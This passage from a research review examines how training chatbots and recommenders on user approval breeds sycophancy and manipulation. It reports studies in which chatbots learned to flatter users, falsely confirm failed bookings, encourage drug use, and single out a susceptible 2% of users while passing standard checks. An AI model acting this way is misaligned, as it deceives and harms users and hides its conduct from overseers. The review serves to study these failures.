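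In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight turns with one of two chatbots. One endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, while the other disapproved of users' actions. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

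| Outcome | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the advice that made them less willing to make peace. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after frank advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

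The two experiments with imagined conflicts also tested possible safeguards. Neither a neutral, machine-like style nor telling participants that an AI had written the reply reduced the effect on their judgement, although they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion will not report it in a satisfaction survey.

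Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. Their comparison included only approving and disapproving replies, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. This matters little for training, because the agreeable reply gets the higher rating either way.

Harm from the flattery is also harder to establish in the live chats, because no outsider had judged who was right. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Some of the people who became surer of themselves may therefore have had good reason. The researchers also measured return by asking people about their preference straight after one conversation, which is weaker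 evidence than seeing who came back.

### What reward models learn from these judgements

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time.

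Crowdworkers made the same kind of mistake. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging answers to somebody else's mistaken belief. The sycophantic answers were also unusually convincing, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model scores skilled flattery, which heavy optimisation might produce in a chatbot.

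More recent reward models have a similar weakness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The factual replies scored higher on most of the others, so training a chatbot with these reward models could make it more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

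### How a biased score changes the chatbot

Shapira and colleagues also worked out how far a biased reward should shift a chatbot's behaviour. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers to a prompt get one score and all correcting answers get another. The chance that the chatbot agrees with the user's mistake after idealised training is then:

new chance = p × eᵃ / (p × eᵃ + 1 − p)

p is the chance of agreeing before training, and a is the score advantage of agreeing multiplied by the strength of the optimisation. If p is 20% and a is 1, the chatbot agrees 40% of the time after training. If correcting the user scores higher, so a is −1, the rate falls to 8%.

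This kind of training strengthens a tendency the chatbot already has, so how often it agreed before training matters as much as the reward. When a = 1, a chatbot that agreed 90% of the time can reach only 96%, while one that agreed once in 1,000 answers will agree about three times in 1,000.

The researchers used best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, to check whether sycophancy changed in the predicted direction. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and rarer on the other prompts.

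This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in 2023. Best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model made a chatbot less likely to repeat a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. But during its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it. It already did both when reinforcement learning began.

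Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by changing nothing else. They trained copies of a small, freely available Llama model from Meta with scores from an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, the judge rewarded the value in one copy and its opposite in another. After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, and those rewarded for the opposites did so 36.9% of the time. The gap had been only 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values.

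That is direct evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy, though the effect was small and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Of twenty values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. No user took part in this training, so replacing users' ratings with an AI judge may not prevent flattery.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found much larger effects when they trained chatbots on thumbs ratings from simulated users. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, is the source of the restaurant-booking example. They started with a Llama model that had already had safety training, and used a second language model to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies. They labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down,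 trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use, and gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, the booking software failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.
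- In advice conversations, users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions in how they asked a question and liked answers that agreed.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, often within a few rounds. It encouraged dangerous habits, said that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and endorsed extreme political views. Some of this goes well beyond flattery, since the false booking confirmations are deception and the one-sided advice steered people towards actions that would make them rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

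They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while everyone else got appropriate answers. These descriptions originally portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but the result did not depend on that clue.

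This kind of harm is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often changed little after the training, and in the 2% case they were no different from the original model's. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and filtering out harmful examples, but these helped only partly.

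### How realistic the simulated users are

Because a language model simulated the users' feedback, the results don't show how many real people would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues consider the simulated feedback plausible for at least some minorities of users, but they call the advice setting unrealistic. They chose all four settings because they expected problems there. The simulated ratings were also the chatbot's main source of reward, whereas Meta combined hearts with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. A company that combines signals as Meta did should expect milder effects.

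The result for the 2% is still worrying, because it requires only that a few users reward harmful answers and that their messages distinguish them from other users. The experiments on quarrels make the first condition more believable, since ordinary adults gave higher ratings to advice that took their side, though siding with someone in a mild quarrel is very different from encouraging drug use. The booking case doesn't require unusual users, because people can't mark down an error they can't see.

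### Measuring sycophancy after each stage of training

If rewarding approval were the main cause of sycophancy, chatbots should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers have released the version produced by each training stage.

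After supervised training on example answers, these models go through *preference training*, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt to make the model more likely to write the better kind. It needs no separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after this stage.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
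| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change across all nine was +0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy in advice had appeared earlier, when scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the end of pre-training and the end of supervised training. OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

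Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training examples triggered a pattern of activity inside each model that accompanies sycophantic answers. Supervised and preference examples triggered it to a broadly similar degree, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many supervised examples. The researchers conclude that developers' choice of examples may be more to blame than users' preferences. The number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence, however, because a preference example contrasts two answers and may teach a model more than a single answer does.

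The study has a more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. Stronger chatbots that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the supervised examples. A new model could therefore learn flattery by imitating an older one that had learned it from people's approval.

### Why other studies of the same stages disagree

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, also studied OLMo 3 and found a much larger effect. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

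The training data caused this even though it contained no clear examples of a chatbot giving in. For about half of the pairs, OLMo 3's developers had used a strong model to write the better answer and a weak one to write the worse. The strong model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the weak one to give in to objections. Training on these pairs alone took the new model's rate of giving in to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the weak model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

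Imitating the strong model's answers without the contrast produced less than half of the increase. The new model seems to have learned a difference between the two sets of answers that was spread thinly over the whole dataset. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar failure to find the source, in which removing the 30,000 pairs that a detector rated most sycophantic only slightly reduced the behaviour.

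The different tests probably explain much of the disagreement over OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues used short objections, such as telling the model it was wrong. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions, with objections that escalated to arguments and citations. In their test, the model already gave in 60.5% of the time before preference training. That left less room for an increase, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the odds of giving in had grown as much as in Blank and colleagues' study, the rate would have risen to about 84%, but it rose only to 63.8%.

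Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies mixed up two behaviours. One is being swayed by a claim in the question itself, such as "I think the answer is B". The researchers tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model did this after pre-training alone, and each gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Ordinary text contains many patterns that would teach a model to do this.

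The other behaviour is dropping an answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Models with only pre-training mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave in more often, including those whose only further training was supervised. Preference training then made Tülu 3 less likely to give in and OLMo 2 more likely.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's suggestion outweighs its lead, which is how strongly it favoured its original answer over the suggested one. If a suggestion is worth 2 points, a model with a lead of 1 point will change its answer but a model with a lead of 3 won't, even though both gave the suggestion the same weight. Post-training greatly increased these leads, which can make a model look more independent than it is.

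### How the results fit together

The preference training in these open models depended little on users' approval. Most of the pairs for OLMo 3 either contrasted strong and weak models or were judged by a GPT model, and a GPT model also judged the pairs for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a chatbot can become sycophantic without training on thumbs ratings, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company adds such ratings.

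Live ratings could make flattery worse than curated comparisons do. Users judge answers to their own questions, so a user with a false belief also decides whether the correction deserves a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's visitors is compatible with this conjecture, but nobody has tested it directly. A user's messages also give the chatbot information about the person who will rate it, whereas it usually has none about a paid annotator. The chatbot in the simulations used such information to single out its 2% of users.

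A reward can also strengthen a trait it did not create. In the formula above, a chatbot that never agreed with a mistake would not start doing so, whatever the reward. Supervised training may supply the habit, and a reward for approval may then make it more common. This would fit OpenAI's experience, since its chief executive found the version of GPT-4o from before the thumbs signal too sycophantic, and the next version was worse.

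A company that stops training on thumbs ratings should not expect sycophancy to disappear, because some of it does not come from training on ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

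A company with a popular chatbot could measure the effect of approval directly. It would start from one supervised model and train copies that differed only in the source of one reward signal:

- thumbs ratings from users on their own conversations
- thumbs ratings from independent annotators who read the same conversations
- the users' ratings, shuffled at random among the answers

The copy trained on shuffled ratings would show how much training changes the chatbot when the ratings carry no information. If rewarding approval causes sycophancy, the copy trained on users' real ratings should become more sycophantic than the shuffled one, and the gap should grow as the ratings get more weight. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate answers to their own prompts, the copy trained on users' real ratings should also be more sycophantic than the one trained on annotators' ratings.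 Meta's experiment with hearts had almost the right design, since its three chatbots differed only in how much weight hearts got, but its main results were about helpfulness, safety and farewells.

The tests would need questions with known answers and a check for how often the model changes its answer without pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, includes such a check by sometimes replacing the user's objection with a neutral remark. The company should also report results separately for users who seem especially trusting or dependent, because an average could hide harm to 2% of users. About 2,100 questions per copy of the model would be enough to detect a rise in sycophancy from 30% to 34%. Repeating the training would cost more, but a single run can't separate the effect of the ratings from random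 variation.

Finding where sycophancy begins would take a second experiment. Researchers could pre-train a model on text from before chatbots were common, then fine-tune one copy on examples written by people and another on examples written by existing chatbots. If only the second copy became sycophantic, it probably learned this from the chatbots' examples, and those chatbots may have learned it from training on people's approval. If both copies became equally sycophantic, the chatbots' examples could not be the main cause.

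## How far the comparison between video and chatbots holds

Video platforms have optimised behavioural signals for much longer than chatbots have, but their record is a useful guide to what chatbots will become only if chatbots share the features that caused the trouble on video sites. Chatbots share some of those features more than others.

| Feature | Video platform | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts to the signal | The ranking, and creators who want to be recommended | The model that writes the answers |
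| What the system can offer | Videos that already exist | A new answer for one person |
| Most common signals | Clicks and watch time | The user's next message, or whether they come back |
| What users know when they react | Usually whether they enjoyed the video | Often not whether the answer is right |
| Outside check | Evaluators' ratings, on some subjects | Programs that test code or sums, but little for personal advice |
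| Undoing a mistake | Creators need time to change what they make | The company can return to an earlier version |

### How creators adapt to a ranking

YouTube's recommender never made a misleading video. It rewarded people who did. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a competition in which each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much into gaming tricks, such as a sensational title. In their simplest version:

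engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = quality − tricks/t + α

cost to the creator = quality + γ × tricks

Here, t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the baseline benefit of an item made with no effort. The relative cost of tricks, γ, is at least 0 but below 1, so tricks are the cheaper way to raise engagement. A creator gains 1 if the platform recommends their item. The platform knows each user's tolerance and recommends the item with the most engagement, excluding any that the user would be better off skipping.

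Suppose there are two creators, every user has t = 1 and α = 1, and tricks are free. If the platform recommends at random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so both make the no-effort item and users get a benefit of 1. If it ranks by engagement, each creator can add one unit of tricks, which reduces the user's benefit to 0. Any further tricks would drive the user away unless the creator added an equal amount of quality. At equilibrium, where neither creator can gain by changing strategy, both add further tricks and matching quality to varying degrees.

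| How the platform recommends | Average quality users see | Average tricks users see | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking gets users better-made items, but the tricks cancel the whole benefit. Ranking by quality would be best, though a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

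Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation whenever users are identical and α is positive. If tricks take creators some effort, users may keep part of the benefit, but less than they would get from random recommendation. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit from either method. The random feed in this comparison assumes that creators have stopped competing for engagement, so it differs from a random draw of today's videos.

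The result can reverse when users differ. Another version of the model uses the two-selves account of long sessions, with moreish content as the trick. Suppose tricks are free and viewers fall into two equal groups. One group values each item at barely more than the alternative use of their time, and the other values it at 20% more. If the alternative is worth 1 per item, the paper's formulas give an average benefit of about 0.14 under engagement ranking and 0.10 under random recommendation. Creators have to make substantial items with hardly any tricks to attract the first group, which is less tolerant, and the second group enjoys those items too. But if the second group values items at twice the alternative, creators often aim very moreish items at that group alone, and the average benefit is 0.17 under engagement ranking and 0.50 under random recommendation.

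The model assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it, so they can refuse anything harmful and their benefit never falls below zero. Real viewers can believe a false video or regret a long night of watching, so they may end up worse off than the model allows. Creators may also behave better than the model assumes, since some care about their work and reputation as well as being recommended.

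The evidence for the model is thin. It predicts that high-quality items will tend to contain more tricks, because users put up with tricks only when the quality makes up for them. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on survey data about tweets, using the tweeter's anger as the trick and the number of favourites as quality. The correlation was weakly positive, at 0.13 in Twitter's ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Favourites are also a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may itself attract them.

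Training applies the reward directly to a chatbot's answers, whereas a video ranking shapes new videos through creators, who have to guess what it rewards and decide whether to go along with it. A flaw in a chatbot can therefore appear in one training run and reach every user on the day of release, but the company can also remove it quickly. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, while YouTube could not recover the videos that creators would have made under a different ranking.

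Some systems combine the two cases. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study language models that compete for audiences, so the creator is a trained model. *KARMA* (2026) describes training a reward model to predict social media engagement, including replies and upvotes, and then using it to train a chatbot. It acknowledges that these signals may carry the biases of a particular site or group of users, which could pass into the chatbot.

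### Choosing a video and writing an answer

A recommender can exploit an error in its signal only if an existing item triggers that error, whereas a chatbot can write a reply that does. If each word of a 100-word reply had just two acceptable choices, more than a million trillion trillion replies would be possible, compared with the one or two thousand posts that X considers when a user opens the feed.

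Optimisation pressure depends on how hard the company searches the range of possible answers, so a larger range doesn't necessarily mean more pressure. A feed that keeps only the few dozen highest-scoring posts on every visit may apply more pressure than a chatbot whose training gave hearts a small weight. But with a larger range, the company can't list the possible failures in advance by looking through a catalogue.

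Another worry is that chatbots, because they write for one person at a time, will find the argument most likely to work on each user. The evidence for this is weak so far. Argyle et al. (2025) found that all four kinds of persuasive AI they tested changed people's attitudes, but tailored messages and conversations with the AI did little better than one generic message. Chatbots can still be very persuasive without tailoring. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

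However, a chatbot trained on approval may not need a personal argument to do harm. It can just learn which users reward a bad answer, as the chatbot in the simulations did with 2% of its users. Recommender systems already do something similar when they find the small group who will watch a video that bores everyone else. Chatbots differ mainly in that users tell them more and they can write a bad answer that doesn't exist yet.

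### What the signals reveal

A feed gets a signal from almost every item it shows, even if the user only scrolls past. Meta AI users gave hearts to about one reply in 1,000. But chatbot logs contain a request in the user's own words, which video logs mostly lack. A company can compare the answer with that request, and can often see from the next message whether the user had to ask again. Someone who opens a video app usually types nothing, so the platform has to guess what they came for.

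Users' beliefs about the system also affect the signals. In an experiment reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants who got slightly different information about what data an algorithm tracked engaged with it very differently, although the algorithm was the same. Feed users have a reason to behave strategically, because their clicks shape what they see next. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer may have less reason to, since the rating rarely has a visible effect on their next conversation.

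The largest difference may be in what users know. A viewer is the best judge of whether a comedy video was funny, but people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can judge the tone of the reply but not whether it is true, and any consequences come after the rating.

This contrast depends more on why people visit than on which product they use. Someone watching a medical video is like the person asking about medicines, and someone chatting with an AI character for fun is more like the viewer of the comedy. The comparison with video platforms is therefore strongest for AI companions, which offer entertainment and have no correct answer to check against. It is weakest for code and mathematics, where a program can often test the answer and developers can use the result in the reward. Personal advice is in some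 ways worse than either, because the user often can't judge it and no program can check it.

### Whether a system can learn to change its users

A system can also raise its score by changing the people it serves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score higher by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, which happens if people's interests narrow or the least predictable people leave.

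Such a strategy matters only if training can find it. A system that learns only from the next click gets no credit for making next month's clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues showed that selecting among such systems can supply that credit. They ran 20 simulated news recommenders side by side, each learning only from immediate clicks. Every ten steps, they replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same accuracy, selection caused more change only among recommenders that were right over 60% of the time.

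In this simulation, showing people an article on a topic always increased their interest in it, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real users change. It is relevant because companies also test several versions and keep the winner. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that repeated retraining and tuning may favour long-term manipulation even if the company trains each model only on short-term results. Nie and colleagues ran week-long tests on Meta's AI characters. A version that made people more dependent within the week would have had an advantage, but the tests would not have detected an effect that took months.

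*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why the period over which a system optimises matters. In its example, Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the first one he sees scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that optimises over two steps gains nothing by converting him, but one that optimises over three gains 100.

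Clickbait raises the score today but reduces trust in the platform later, so a system optimised over a short period won't avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. However, a longer period can also make it worthwhile for the system to influence users slowly.

A chatbot can influence the person who rates it within a single reply, because people rate an answer after reading it. The usual training on human comparisons therefore rewards whatever wins the rater over by the end of the reply, which may be a good argument, flattery or an air of authority. Some researchers also train chatbots to look further ahead. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes simulating how a conversation might continue and favouring replies that lead to more engagement later on.

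In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders on simulated users whose preferences could drift. Users with certain preferences behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The table shows how each recommender's choices score under three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Their original preferences | Preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
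|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. A company that measured only engagement would have seen a clear success. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' preferences increased engagement, and they point out that nobody had measured how much real recommenders change users' preferences.

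### Evidence from real feeds and chatbots

The best evidence that a real feed can change its users comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other side did not measurably change.

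Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists and they kept following those accounts. A large study of Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. If some effects outlast the feed that caused them, that result doesn't rule out that the algorithmic feed had political effects earlier.

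The X experiment shows a lasting influence on users' opinions, but not that X's system gained from it. The change may have been a by-product of promoting posts that got reactions. To support the argument about incentives, researchers would also have to show that users became more engaged because their views had changed, and that training then favoured recommendations that caused such changes.

Short exposure to slanted recommendations seems to have little effect on people's opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site built to resemble YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), reports that slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how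 long, but hardly changed their opinions. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments are evidence against the idea that a few videos can radicalise an ordinary viewer, but they can't rule out slow change over years or effects on unusually susceptible people.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides evidence of the feedback loop. In a large field experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour. The change in engagement lasted after the campaign ended, and the recommender seems to have sustained it.

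Chatbots can influence people too, although there are few longer studies. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences for talking to an AI or a human about personal issues shifted, even among those who had not chosen AI support. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to make 53 people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient. The chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the rating scale, unless their first rating was exactly in the middle. Extreme first ratings tend to drift that way anyway, so the result depends heavily on the comparison with a neutral chatbot.

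Repeated use doesn't always deepen attachment. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which people grew less attracted to a chatbot over seven short conversations. It also describes a five-week study that linked longer ChatGPT use to loneliness and emotional dependence. That study had no control group, and lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more.

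These findings make influence on users credible, but none shows a deployed chatbot learning to change its users because doing so raised its score. The clearest demonstrations so far come from simulations, including the one in which a chatbot talked hesitant users into risky choices that they later rated well.

Even a proven change in users isn't necessarily harmful. A good tutor changes what students enjoy reading, and a therapist may change what a client wants. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that judging whether a change is harmful requires knowing what people want their own preferences to be. A recommender's logs don't record that, and a chatbot could ask users but might influence their answers.

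### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson from video is that a better signal still needs a separate check. Watch time corrected some of the errors of clicks but introduced others, and new signals for chatbots could do the same. The warning about longer periods also applies, because a chatbot company that replaces thumbs ratings with monthly retention may get less of the flattery that users soon tire of, but it also gives its system more opportunity to gain from users' dependence.

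Other lessons from video don't apply well to chatbots. A video platform can watch creators adapt over months, but a chatbot company may have only the time between training and release to catch a problem. Chatbots also don't necessarily hold people's attention for longer, since training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too soon.

The theory of creators' adaptation may describe the market for chatbots, though it doesn't describe what happens inside a single chatbot. Companies that want visitors to Chatbot Arena to prefer their models are in much the same position as creators who want YouTube to recommend their videos, and they may find it easier to make their models flattering than accurate.

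## Better measures and how each can fail

A company that distrusts clicks and thumbs ratings can instead ask users what they valued, infer it from combinations of actions, wait for later outcomes, optimise less hard, or train a chatbot for its users' well-being. Most of these replace one proxy with another, so the company also has to check what happens when it optimises for the new one.

### Asking about a single post or video

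*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. Five already surveyed users about individual items and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. One advantage of these surveys over clicks is that the platform chooses at random whom to ask. A small share of users often produces most of the clicks and comments, so a feed trained on those gives quieter people little influence.

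The main drawback is that answers are scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a one-tap question on only about 0.5% of video views because questions interrupt people, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those questions, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The question also appears only after seven seconds or half of the video, so the company learns little about videos that people skip right away.

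With so few answers, predictions tend to be weak. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. At that correlation, a video whose predicted rating is two standard deviations above average will, on average, have an actual rating only 0.4 standard deviations above.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives more encouraging figures. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's older rules marked a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on the ratings. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. As with YouTube's satisfaction metric, the test counted the same kind of answer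 that the model had learned to predict, so it is a weak check on whether the question is a good measure.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change the answers. Workshop participants often got different answers when they asked whether a post made the user angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube once addressed this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company can try one wording after another until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion.

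Companies also choose questions for their commercial usefulness. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 study at Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions about a video: whether it was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. When a model predicting whether viewers would return the next day was given their answers to the last question, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

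Bakhshi and colleagues present the intention to return as a sign of long-term user value, though they acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test cannot establish value over a longer period. A user who found a video worth her time may have no wish to return the next day because she already got what she needed. If a company keeps only the survey questions that predict retention, its survey will end up measuring retention instead of value.

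### Asking about the whole feed, or a whole life

People can also describe the feed they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged posts themselves, and their feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than random feeds did. Their feeds included about as much material from the other political side as the engagement-maximising feed. This is reassuring because, in the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by stated preferences removed many of the other side's tweets.

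*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people liked posts better when an interview about what they wanted to see had shaped their feed. The interview also seems to have made them harder to please, and most people may not make the effort to do one. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any ranking control besides the follow button.

Survey questions about life in general come closest to measuring user value, but changing a ranking barely affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that typical effects on well-being and polarisation are below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 answers in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 160,000. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test its "meaningful social interactions" ranking and found no difference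 in well-being between people who had the ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

Narrower survey questions are more sensitive than general ones. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being did not change. A small average change can also hide a larger effect on a minority of users, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

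### Scoring the posts themselves

A platform can also rank posts by their content, using software that recognises qualities such as reasoning, compassion or insult. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five such rankings with a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to the platforms' usual rankings for six months around the 2024 US presidential election.

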